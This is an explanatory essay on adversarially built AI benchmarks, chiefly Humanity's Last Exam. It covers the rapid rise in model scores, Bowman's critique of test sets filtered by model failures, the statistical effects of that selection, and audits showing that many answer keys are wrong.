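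Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly. By February 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web, had reached 26.6 percent. In *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts*, Appleton (2025) guessed that the exam might last a year. In July, xAI announced a score of 44.4 percent for Grok 4. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them, according to hugobowne's *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 74.2 percent with tools for the model of that name.

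The first and last scores aren't fully comparable, because o1 had no tools. Web search is especially useful on an exam that selected for obscure knowledge, though tools added only about eight points for Mythos Preview. The questions have also been public since early 2025, so later models may have seen some of the answers. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on one, but answers could still have leaked into the training data. Even so, neither tools nor leaks seems likely to explain most of a 66-point rise in under two years.

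The exam lasted longer than some contributors expected. One of them, cesaregardito, had bet that models would beat it by Christmas 2025, and the exam's makers had predicted scores above 50 percent by the end of that year. In February 2026, Texas A&M University reported that the best models still scored around 40 to 50 percent.

But Humanity's Last Exam didn't stay hard for long by the standards of earlier tests. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, told Scale AI that the best score on his MATH benchmark had risen from under 10 percent to over 90 in three years. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam has made most of that gain in less than two. Some of the remaining points may be out of reach because of errors in the answer key. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes an updated version, HLE-Rolling, which researchers are meant to switch to once models reach the original's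 noise ceiling.

Screening questions against current models guarantees a low starting score, but it does not show much about how long the score will stay low, because the questions that get through may be only slightly too hard for those models or far beyond them. On the logistic curve that test designers use, a model has about a 12 percent chance of answering a question whose difficulty is two units above its ability. If five equally able models each try such a question independently, all five will fail about half the time, so many of these questions will survive the screening. An exam made entirely of them would look almost impossible at its release, but a new model two units more able would get half of them right.

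This is a problem for one round of hunting, but Nie, Kiela and their colleagues proposed repeated rounds. Humanity's Last Exam used their method to write its questions and then became a fixed benchmark. Scale AI acknowledged at the outset that AI would eventually surpass every static benchmark. The rapid rise in scores on the exam therefore supports the argument for repeated rounds over the hope that one sufficiently hard set of questions could be the last anyone needs.

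Humanity's Last Exam also shows how expensive more rounds would be. Its prizes alone came to $200 per public question, while an Adversarial NLI question cost about a dollar in total, and many experts received only coauthorship for their work. HLE-Rolling isn't yet a second round of hunting, because its harder questions came from a set the organizers were already holding back.

Repeated rounds may also eventually run out of people who can write the questions. Writers have to know the answer or be able to recognize it, so they would have nothing to ask a model that knew everything the experts know. An economist who contributed to the exam addresses this problem in Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity’s Last Exam in Nature* by suggesting that people start asking AI questions nobody can answer yet, such as how to cure cancer. A correct answer would be impressive, but a wrong one couldn't serve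 as a counterexample, because nobody could immediately tell that it was wrong.

### What the failures are good for

Even if an adversarial test doesn't last, the failures it finds may be worth collecting, most obviously for diagnosis. An ordinary benchmark might show that a model gets 8 percent of questions wrong, while a set of confirmed failures can show what those questions have in common.

Nie and colleagues had 500 failures from each round sorted by the kind of reasoning involved. Numbers, often dates and ages, played a part in 38 percent of the failures in the first round but in fewer than 20 percent in the third. Failures that depended on word meanings, such as synonyms and opposites, rose from 13 percent to more than a quarter. The researchers think retraining had made the models more robust and forced writers to be more inventive.

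That may be right, but the third round also used new kinds of passages, and fiction probably contains fewer dates than Wikipedia. The percentages also depend on what the writers chose to try. If 40 percent of their attempts involve numbers, 40 percent of the failures will too, even if the model is no worse with numbers than with anything else. To find out whether it is worse, researchers would need to sort the attempts that didn't fool the model in the same way.

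Better evidence comes from tests that other researchers wrote. RoBERTa's score on a test of numerical reasoning rose from 62 to 81 percent when Nie and colleagues added their adversarial data to its training. So the people who wrote the adversarial examples seem to have found a real weakness with numbers, and training on the failures largely repaired it. The same training made almost no difference to RoBERTa's scores on a test of negation.

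The way failures were selected can also make a diagnosis misleading. Most models that took Humanity's Last Exam were very confident in their wrong answers. GPT-4o's calibration error, the typical gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right, was 89 percent. But suppose a model says it is 80 percent sure of each of its answers to 100 questions, and exactly 80 are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but if the organizers keep only the 20 it got wrong, it will look very overconfident. GPT-5's calibration error of 50 percent is more informative because GPT-5 came out after the screening, though it was still measured on questions that other models had got wrong.

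Humanity's Last Exam also excluded some failures that would have been useful for diagnosis. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam*, the same economist recalls his son's idea of asking for hyperfactorials. (The hyperfactorial of 3 is $1^1 \times 2^2 \times 3^3$, or 108.) They found fairly small numbers for which every model gave a wrong answer, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple. This made sense for an exam about expert knowledge, but someone deciding whether to trust a model with a spreadsheet would probably rather know how it does on hyperfactorials than on the hummingbird question.

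The second use is training. Nie and colleagues replaced some of a model's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data. Its score rose from 45 to 73 percent on the first-round questions and by about 15 points on the later rounds. On ordinary tests, its scores changed by half a point or less. So for the same number of examples, training on failures improved the model much more on difficult cases, with almost no loss on easy ones. Some of that gain may come from the clues in the statements, and Kiela and colleagues caution that adversarial data doesn't always help and recommend mixing it with ordinary data.

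Finding a model's failures can also correct exaggerated claims. When Dynabench began, some people thought classifying reviews as positive or negative was a solved problem, and companies were using models as if it were. Writers on the platform fooled the target models with 35 percent of their examples, and other people confirmed the labels. This showed that people could still write plain sentences that other people understood but the models misclassified, though it didn't measure how often the models misclassified ordinary reviews.

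Such a refutation applies only to the models that people tested. Kiela and colleagues also pointed out that GPT-3 barely beat chance on Adversarial NLI, and took this as evidence that models were still far from human performance on the task. That was a fair reading of GPT-3 in 2021, but GPT-3's score would be a poor reason to doubt a model released today.

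## The case against scoring models on examples chosen because a model failed

Models first scored very low on Humanity's Last Exam because its organizers had removed the questions that leading models could answer. Samuel Bowman, who wrote the critique of language benchmarks with George Dahl, argued in his 2022 talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that such scores can't measure ability at all.

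Bowman objects to benchmarks that consist entirely of examples on which a specific system fails. He calls this way of making benchmarks "unfixably broken", but he thinks searching for failures is a promising way to collect training data, study how a model behaves, and compare the robustness of a known set of models.

### Bowman's three objections

He argues first that the method hides a test's flaws. A reading test should cover the ways people actually use language, isolate the skills a reader needs and contain no clues that let a poor reader score well. Many language benchmarks don't meet these conditions, and their flaws become visible when a model that still makes silly mistakes scores close to 100 percent. If the designers keep only the questions that the best model fails, scores drop and this evidence of a flawed test disappears, even though the questions may be no more representative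 than before.

Tests built from a target model's failures may well cover fewer skills, because filtering removes whatever that model already does well. If the target never makes a mistake about dates, the test will contain no questions that depend on dates, and a later model that handles dates badly will lose no marks. Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making a useful benchmark.

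A test made of questions that one model got wrong also can't rank models fairly. That model will score zero by design, and models that resemble it will score low too. Other models have an advantage because nobody chose the questions for their weaknesses. Bowman calls this a ranking artifact, meaning a predictable pattern in the rankings that has nothing to do with ability.

Bowman and Dahl had already pointed out that a new model can top the leaderboard just by making different errors from the target, not necessarily fewer, because the test doesn't include the questions that would expose its new errors. A team could even exploit this by avoiding the data that the target's developers had used, so that the two models would be less likely to share mistakes.

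The last objection is that the score has no absolute meaning, which Bowman argues by applying the method to a person. Suppose researchers give one competent English speaker, Alice, thousands of reading questions and keep only those on which other people agree with each other and disagree with her. Everyone makes mistakes, and some questions are debatable, so the researchers will eventually have enough for a test. Alice would score zero on it, but nobody would conclude that she can't read, and a model's zero on a test made the same way is no better as evidence that the model can't.

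Other people confirmed the answers to Alice's questions, so the same kind of confirmation doesn't answer the objection to adversarial testing, though its advocates might say it does. The number of questions the researchers had to go through to find Alice's errors distinguishes her from someone who can't read, but the finished test doesn't record that number.

Model errors are easier to find when the questions are debatable. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but many pedants and regulators have argued for yes. A writer who sees the model's answer first can defend the opposite answer, perhaps without noticing the bias. Bowman also worries that people will report scores on examples chosen because a model failed as if they measured a model's overall ability, a form of what he calls underclaiming.

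### What selection does to a score

These effects can be large. Suppose a test-maker has 1,000 questions, and a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of the first 500 correctly and a 10 percent chance on each of the others, so it averages 50 percent. The test-maker runs it once and keeps the questions the model gets wrong, about 50 from the first group and 450 from the second.

The model's score on these 500 questions is zero, because that is how the test-maker chose them. If the same model takes the test again, we would expect it to score

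$$\frac{50\times 0.9+450\times 0.1}{500}=\frac{90}{500}=18\%$$

The score has gone from zero to 18 percent with no change in ability, because some of the original failures were bad luck, which doesn't usually repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A second model illustrates Bowman and Dahl's point about different errors. Suppose it also averages 50 percent on the 1,000 questions, but its strengths are unrelated to the first model's. The questions the first model failed are no harder than average for the second, so it should score about 50 percent on the filtered test. That is nearly three times the first model's score, though the two models are equally good. Even a worse model, with an average of 40 percent and unrelated strengths, would beat the first model by 22 points.

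More generally, if the target answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its expected score on a second run is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all the original questions, divided by the average of $1-p$. The rebound therefore depends heavily on how consistent the model is. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question will stay at zero, while one with an even chance of answering each question correctly will return to 50 percent, its expected score without filtering.

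Researchers can easily avoid mistaking the rebound for progress by measuring the model again after selecting the problems. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of self-improving models, selected problems by how often a model had solved them in eight tries. It then measured every problem again with 128 new tries and used the second result as the baseline. The average solve rate rose from 52.2 to 55.2 percent between the two measurements, before any training. In the worked example, a fresh baseline would be 18 percent instead of zero, but it would not remove the second model's 32-point advantage.

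The opposite error occurs at the top of leaderboards, where the leading model's score tends to be too high because the model is probably lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction for this error by ranking the models on half of the questions and scoring them on the other half.

The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam, such as o1's 8 percent, include some of this rebound. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The later rise to 74 percent is far too large for a rebound to explain, although some of it may have come from newer models having different weaknesses from the models used for screening.

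The second model in the example is an extreme case, because real models tend to fail the same questions. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) reports that two runs with different models on SWE-bench disagree on an average of 21 percent of tasks, mostly because the newer model solved tasks that the older one had failed. In the example, two runs of the same model would disagree on 18 percent of questions, and the two unrelated models would disagree on 50 percent. If the second model disagreed with the first on only 21 percent, it would score 21 percent on the filtered test, a lead of three points. So Bowman is right about the direction of the distortion, but we can't tell from the arithmetic how large it is in practice.

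### Eighteen models and four datasets

The first large experiment on this was Phang, Chen and colleagues' *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which Bowman coauthored. The researchers used each of 18 language models both as a target and as a model to be tested. They filtered four existing datasets. MNLI and SNLI consist of inference questions like the one about the goose, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

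They adapted a filtering algorithm called AFLite, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train the target model on a small part of the training questions, then use it to convert every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random selection of training questions, and have them answer the test questions.
3. Remove each test question that a large enough share of the classifiers got right, and remove the easiest training questions too.
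4. Repeat with the remaining questions until there are few easy ones left to remove.

The classifiers are weak, so if most of them can answer a question, the target's representation has made it easy. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the test questions. The researchers then trained all 18 models separately in the ordinary way and tested them on the remaining questions.

Filtering lowered the scores of nearly every model, and stronger targets generally produced harder tests. Most of the models had scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest target, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45 percent, where guessing would get about 33. This partly supports the advocates of adversarial testing, because the remaining questions were hard for all the models, not just the target. The effect was smaller on the two common-sense tests,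 where most models still did far better than chance.

The rankings were much less reliable. On MNLI and SNLI, the order of the models changed greatly with the target the researchers used. On the common-sense tests, the stronger models still tended to score higher, but the exact order also varied. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering may make a test unsuitable for comparing models, or may leave so many hard questions that every model is close to guessing. All 18 models scored between 35 and 45 percent on MNLI, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

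However, luck can't explain why the targeted models fell in the rankings. When the researchers used a model to filter a test, that model almost always fell several places on the filtered test and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall.

Some of the weakest models did slightly better as the targets got stronger, possibly because a strong target's failures include some questions that weak models get right. If so, those models gained from making different errors from the target, as Bowman and Dahl had predicted.

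The filter also disproportionately kept questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the stronger the target model, the less these labelers had agreed on the questions that remained. Comparisons between models therefore depended heavily on the questions whose labels were most likely to be wrong or debatable.

Phang and colleagues also looked at tests that people had written against a model, including Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa again scored below chance on the two rounds written against it, while most other models scored at about chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. Kiela and colleagues had judged earlier that results on Adversarial NLI didn't differ dramatically between models, so dependence on the target was "not necessarily a big problem yet". The new results are consistent with that view, because the questions were hard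 for almost every model, but they were hardest for the target. Only two of the 18 models had been targets for these tests, too few for a firm conclusion.

Phang and colleagues were less critical of adversarial tests than Bowman was in his talk. They think these tests can still be viable if researchers evaluate a wide range of models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the target model's score. Their experiment is strong evidence that such tests penalize the target, but weaker evidence that they make rankings of the other models meaningless, because much of the instability could be noise near the bottom of the scale. The models were also small by today's standards, and the researchers had trained each one for a single kind of test.

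### A legal exam filtered against one model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, August 2026, with additions that November) shows the same problem with current models. Ovcharov used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges and wanted to remove any that a model could answer without reading the question.

It is possible to choose the right answer without seeing the question because the options are complete legal statements. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows Ukraine's civil code will recognize the first as real legal language.

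Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each question, eight times in random order. He removed every question it got right five or more times, which left 8,128. When he tested Haiku again on these, still with the questions hidden, it scored 20.4 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The filtering had fixed the exam for Haiku, but not for GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering and scored 51.5 percent on the same test.

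Ovcharov also tested the models on a sample of 200 of the removed questions. If we weight the two results by the number of questions kept and removed, we get a rough estimate of how each model would do on the whole exam. All of these scores are with the questions hidden:

| Model | Whole exam (estimate) | Removed questions | Kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 60% | 78.9% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 73.0% | 32.0% |
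| Claude Haiku 4.5 (target) | 40% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 66.5% | 25.7% |
| Nova Micro | 32% | 51.8% | 23.3% |

Haiku ranks about third of the 13 models on the whole exam but last on the filtered version, behind models that are clearly worse at the same task. It trails GPT-5.6 by about 21 points on the whole exam and 31 on the filtered version. So GPT-5.6 is better at recognizing the right option, but the filter inflates its lead by about half.

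The filter did work against most other models. Some of their scores came only from a habit of choosing certain answer positions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 29.2 percent because it chose option A 92 percent of the time, and A was the most common correct answer. After Ovcharov subtracted what each model's habits would earn, only four of the 18 models other than Haiku had much left: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Filtering against a fairly weak model had made the exam hard for other weak models, but less so for the strongest ones.

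The strong models might have seen the exam in training, because it has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov checked this by hiding one of the wrong options in each question and asking the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4 percent, so they may have seen some of the exam. But they were no better at picking the right answer on those questions than on others, and Ovcharov found no evidence that memory explained their scores.

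The study covers only one exam and one target, but it includes a comparison with a test that didn't need filtering. In LEXam's four-option questions, which come from Swiss law exams, the options are combinations such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 percent. This fits Bowman's first objection well, because the design of the questions made the test valid, whereas filtering had only kept one model from exploiting the fault.

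### A filter that left the ranking alone

Filtering doesn't always disturb the order of the models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and tested seven models on them. They kept the 1,696 questions that at least one model missed. They then repeated the filtering with one model left out and tested that model on the questions the other six had selected. They report results for six models:

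| Model | All questions | Filtered with the other six | Filtered with all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% |

The models had to rank in the same order in the last column as in the first, because the filter removed only questions that all seven had answered correctly, so each model lost the same number of correct answers. Only the middle column tests whether filtering changes the order, because it scores each model on questions chosen without using that model's answers. The order there is the same, except that Nemotron and Gemma-3, which were less than a point apart in the first column, swap places and end up 0.2 points apart.

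The last two columns also show how much being a target lowered each model's score. Llama lost six points because the test included 191 questions that would have been left out if Llama hadn't missed them. Mistral had just 17 such questions and lost less than a point. Qwen3.8-27B benefited slightly from not being a target. It was 1.9 points behind gemma-4 on the full set and tied with it on the filtered one.

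These distortions are much smaller than those in the legal exam, probably because the filter was mild. It kept nearly two-thirds of the questions, including many that most of the models could answer. The result shows that adversarial filtering can preserve a ranking, which is some evidence against Bowman's claim that the method can't be fixed. But we can infer little from it about filters that keep only questions every model fails.

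Scores on such a test also have no absolute meaning. In late August 2026, the original models scored between 46.9 and 74.6 percent on the filtered test. Twenty-two of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range by October 14, and the best had reached 91.6 percent. Huang and colleagues accept that the range described only the models available in August, but point out that the test still separates strong models from weak ones.

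### Which objections the remedies meet

How much fairer the rankings become with several target models, which both Kiela and colleagues and Ovcharov recommend, depends on the rule for keeping a question. Suppose there are three targets like the model in the worked example, each averaging 50 percent, with unrelated strengths. A new model has the same average and is unrelated to all of them:

| Keep a question if | Questions kept | Each target's next score | New model's score |
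|---|---|---|---|
| the only target fails | 500 | 18% | 50% |
| all three targets fail | 125 | 18% | 50% |
| at least one of three fails | 875 | 45% | 50% |

If all three targets must fail, the selection treats them equally, but the new model is as far ahead of them as before. Humanity's Last Exam used this stricter rule for its short-answer questions. OpenTWBench used the looser rule, which nearly removes the new model's advantage. In this example the looser rule also barely makes the test harder, but real models share enough weaknesses that scores on OpenTWBench still fell by 8 to 15 points.

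The stricter rule is also less unfair than the table suggests, because real models share weaknesses. A new model will often do badly on the same questions as at least some of the targets, and this is more likely when the targets are more varied. There is still little evidence that several targets are enough. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to select its questions and found no significant difference between those families and others, but it compared them with only three models from outside the five families. It was also checking for the opposite bias, since it had kept harmful requests that the selecting models refused, which could make those models look safer than they are.

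Bowman's other objections still apply with more targets. The score depends on which models were available at the time, and the filter can remove whole skills from the test. Phang and colleagues add that with several targets the filter would still favor questions that people disagree about, because it did so with every target they tried.

AdvScore tries to give the score a meaning by comparing models with people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, define it for each question as

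$$\text{AdvScore}=\frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

Here $\mu$ is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's chance, where "skilled" means above average for their group. The score falls if experts disagree about the question (higher $\delta$) and rises if the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones well (higher $\kappa$, at most 1). The probabilities come from item response theory, the family of methods also used for the Epoch index. A dataset's AdvScore is the average score of its questions.

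Sung and colleagues compared four adversarial datasets using thousands of human answers and ten models released up to 2024. Their own dataset, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31, followed by the one from *Trick Me If You Can* at 0.13. The other two had negative scores, meaning that people now found them harder than the models did. For example, GPT-4 answered James Cameron to a question in Bamboogle, one of these two datasets, about who directed the highest-grossing film, while the human response quoted in the paper was that they had no idea.

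AdvScore is therefore useful for noticing when a test is no longer harder for models than for people, and the discount for disagreement helps with badly written questions. It does less to address the objection about absolute scores, because the questions are selected for models' failures and not people's. Suppose that people also average 50 percent on the 1,000 questions in the worked example, and that the questions they get right are unrelated to the ones the model gets right. On the filtered test they would score 50 percent and the model 18, so $\mu$ would be 0.32 even though they did equally well on the full set. The effect on AdvQA is probably smaller, because its writers were trying to fool DistilBERT and T5, which are much weaker than most of the ten models tested. But a positive AdvScore alone can't establish that people are better at the underlying task.

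Reporting results for the unfiltered pool deals with this problem more directly. In the worked example, the model scores 18 percent on the questions that the test-maker kept and 82 percent on the 500 others. The average is 50 percent, its true level on the pool, and the equally able second model also gets 50. This restores a fair ranking and gives the score an absolute meaning, at least for that pool. The test-maker can estimate the average by running only a random sample of the discarded questions. Huang and colleagues report both scores for their models and publish the difficulty of every question.

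The remedy is harder to apply when people write the questions. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were trying to stump the models, so even the questions that failed to do so aren't a fair sample of questions in their subjects. Sampling those failed attempts would only show how the exam's questions compare with everything its contributors tried. Scoring models on the whole pool can also bring back the problem that filtering was supposed to solve, because the best models may all score close to 100 percent.

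Reporting the scores differently cannot answer Bowman's objection that filtering hides the faults of a test. If the pool leaves out important uses of language or contains misleading clues, the average over the whole pool is wrong too. Bowman would rather build hard tests slowly. Designers would decide which subjects and uses of language matter, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample and check it thoroughly. Model failures would still help them decide what to include. He also suggests writing examples to fool unqualified people instead of a model, which can make a test harder without tying it to any model's weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl also see a use for occasional competitions that compare how hard several models are to fool.

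Bowman thinks the slow method is affordable because benchmarks no longer need large training sets, and a hard test can be fairly small. Once models score close to the top, a test has to be larger, which makes it expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 simple inference questions, with ten people labeling each, would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour. Questions that challenge today's models need experts, who charge much more.

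## When the expert and the model disagree, who is right?

The scoring rule counts any answer that differs from the answer key as the model's error. But the people who write hard questions also make mistakes, so a collection of a model's failures will include some questions where the key is wrong.

### How selection concentrates faulty questions

Suppose that 20 of a test's 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and that a model correctly answers 90 percent of the 980 questions with correct keys. It misses 98 of those, and if its answers never match a wrong key, it is also marked wrong on the other 20. So 20 of its 118 failures, or 17 percent, are the test writers' errors. A model that correctly answers 99 percent of the questions with correct keys has only about 30 failures, and about two-thirds of them are due to wrong keys.

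In general, if a share $w$ of the keys is wrong and the model's accuracy on sound questions is $a$, then

$$\text{share of failures with a wrong key}=\frac{w}{w+(1-w)(1-a)}$$

| Accuracy on sound questions | 2% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 18% |
| 90% | 17% | 53% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% |

The writers are equally careful in every row, but the model gets better, so a growing share of its apparent failures are really the writers' mistakes.

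The assumption is a little too strict. A model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the question's writer, or because it saw the key in training. Its wrong answer is then scored as correct.

Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that stumped the models, and about 13,000 of some 70,000 attempts passed. If 2 percent of the attempts had wrong answer keys, nearly all of those 1,400 would have stumped the models, and they would make up 11 percent of the questions that passed. An error rate of 3.3 percent would raise that share to 18 percent. These figures are rough, because many attempts were probably rewordings of the same question and reviewers later removed some of the bad ones. Still, the exam could have ended up with many errors even if the question writers weren't careless.

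Two percent is probably optimistic for work at this level. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives figures from AI checks of 656 mathematics papers posted before August 2026. The checks found a major error, one that forces the author to rework a central claim, in 6 percent of the papers and a minor error in another 30 percent. A paper makes many claims, so the rate per claim is much lower, and some of the AI's findings may be false alarms.

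One mathematician checked such findings by hand. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes running a few dozen published papers in his own areas through AI. It flagged a mistake in each of five papers, including one of his own, and all five mistakes were real. Five is a small number, and if only 55 percent of such flags were correct, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all five were. But these papers had been written by experts and published in journals.

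Selection can concentrate ambiguous questions as well as wrong answer keys. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed questions their filter favored were difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabeled. The datasets had accepted a label if three of five people chose it, so a model could lose a mark for agreeing with the other two. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for such questions and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers will split.

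### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation.

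One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each of which decayed almost at once, and theory predicts that it would be a solid at room temperature. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, would have been marked wrong. In a forum comment on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complained that the question writers had written "gotchas" instead of deep questions.

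FutureHouse blamed the incentive to stump the models, and the review process did little to counter it. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to expect to spend three to five minutes on a question, and that they didn't have to solve it if that would take more than five. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check.

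The exam's makers then ran their own audit and revised their paper. They put the error rate at 18 percent for a subset focused on similar subjects, but said it would rise to 25 percent if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed. So part of the gap between the two audits comes from the rule for counting disagreements. An answer in the exam's key that conflicts with published research may also still be right, because the research could be mistaken or out of date.

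Physics answer keys seem to be about as bad. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well AI monitors judge physics solutions, needed questions with reliable answers. It closely checked 99 multi-step exam questions and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the writer's explanation, and several leading models tried each question eight times. The audit's own reviewers then made the decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the ones that looked fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. No one could resolve the remaining 689.

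It would be wrong to conclude that only 27 percent of the exam was sound. Many of the repairs were to the writer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores, or to notation. We can estimate how many did affect scores from the results on text-only questions, where "repaired" means that the question or its key changed:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
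|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 30 points on the repaired questions and 8 on the whole exam. If all of the gain came from those questions, they made up about 26 percent of the text-only exam.

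The models still got about half of the repaired questions wrong. A faulty question therefore doesn't mean that the model was right, and discarding every disputed failure would remove many real ones. The repairs raised every model's score without changing the models' ranking, so the faults had mainly exaggerated what the models couldn't do. The faults also made the models look more overconfident than they were. GPT-5.2's calibration error on these questions fell from 63 to 28 percent after the repairs.

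These gains may be somewhat too large, because the reviewers knew how the models had answered and models suggested some of the repairs. The new keys may therefore be biased toward the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the Qwen model in their results gained no more than its rivals.

Some of the corrections are also debatable. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. One question was how often the target would accept the proposals if both were the same model. The original answer was "not always", because graphics chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which follows from the algorithm's formula. An engineer who had seen real systems reject a few tokens could reasonably defend the original answer.

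Wrong answer keys matter more now that scores are high. If 18 percent of all the keys are wrong, they could explain at most a fifth of o1's failures when it scored 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 failed only 25.8 percent of the original exam, so if it matched none of the wrong keys, about 70 percent of its failures are on questions with wrong keys. If it matched a fifth of them, roughly as often as Opus 4.6 matched the original keys of the repaired questions, the share is 56 percent. These figures are imprecise because the 18 percent comes from only a few subjects.

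The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent, GPT-6 Astra scored 64 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60 percent. The top two both got 78 percent of the reasoning questions right, but only 58 and 50 percent of the knowledge questions, respectively. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models get one attempt and no tools, and another language model decides whether each answer matches the key.

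Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for HLE-Diamond. Opus 5.5 failed about 320 of the 1,000 questions. If 2 percent of the answer keys are wrong, they account for at most 20 of those failures, or 6 percent. If the refinement had corrected nothing and 16 percent were still wrong, they could account for up to half. The true error rate is presumably much closer to 2 percent, but anyone who wants to use the failures as evidence needs to know it.

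### Corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems went through much more careful review, with expert mathematicians checking each one for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an original estimate that 7 percent of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI also reported that second reviews of a random sample suggested a rate of about 5 percent.

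In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Those 147 problems were 42 percent of the original 350, much higher than the earlier figure.

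The early estimate may have been low partly because the sample was small. The reference site systems-analysis.ru describes a second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Two out of 35 is consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 19 percent. Counting the missing assumptions gives 23 percent, so the definition of an error mattered at least as much as the sample size. But 42 percent is high even by the broader definition, and the human reviewers probably missed errors that the AI later noticed.

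The errors didn't all affect scores in the same way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two corrections from January 2026. For one problem, the grading program was wrong, and GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved it. For the other, the problem statement was wrong, and when Epoch corrected it and re-ran the stronger models, only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Tier 4, the hardest set, had 48 private problems, so each correction added about two percentage points to the score of any model it helped.

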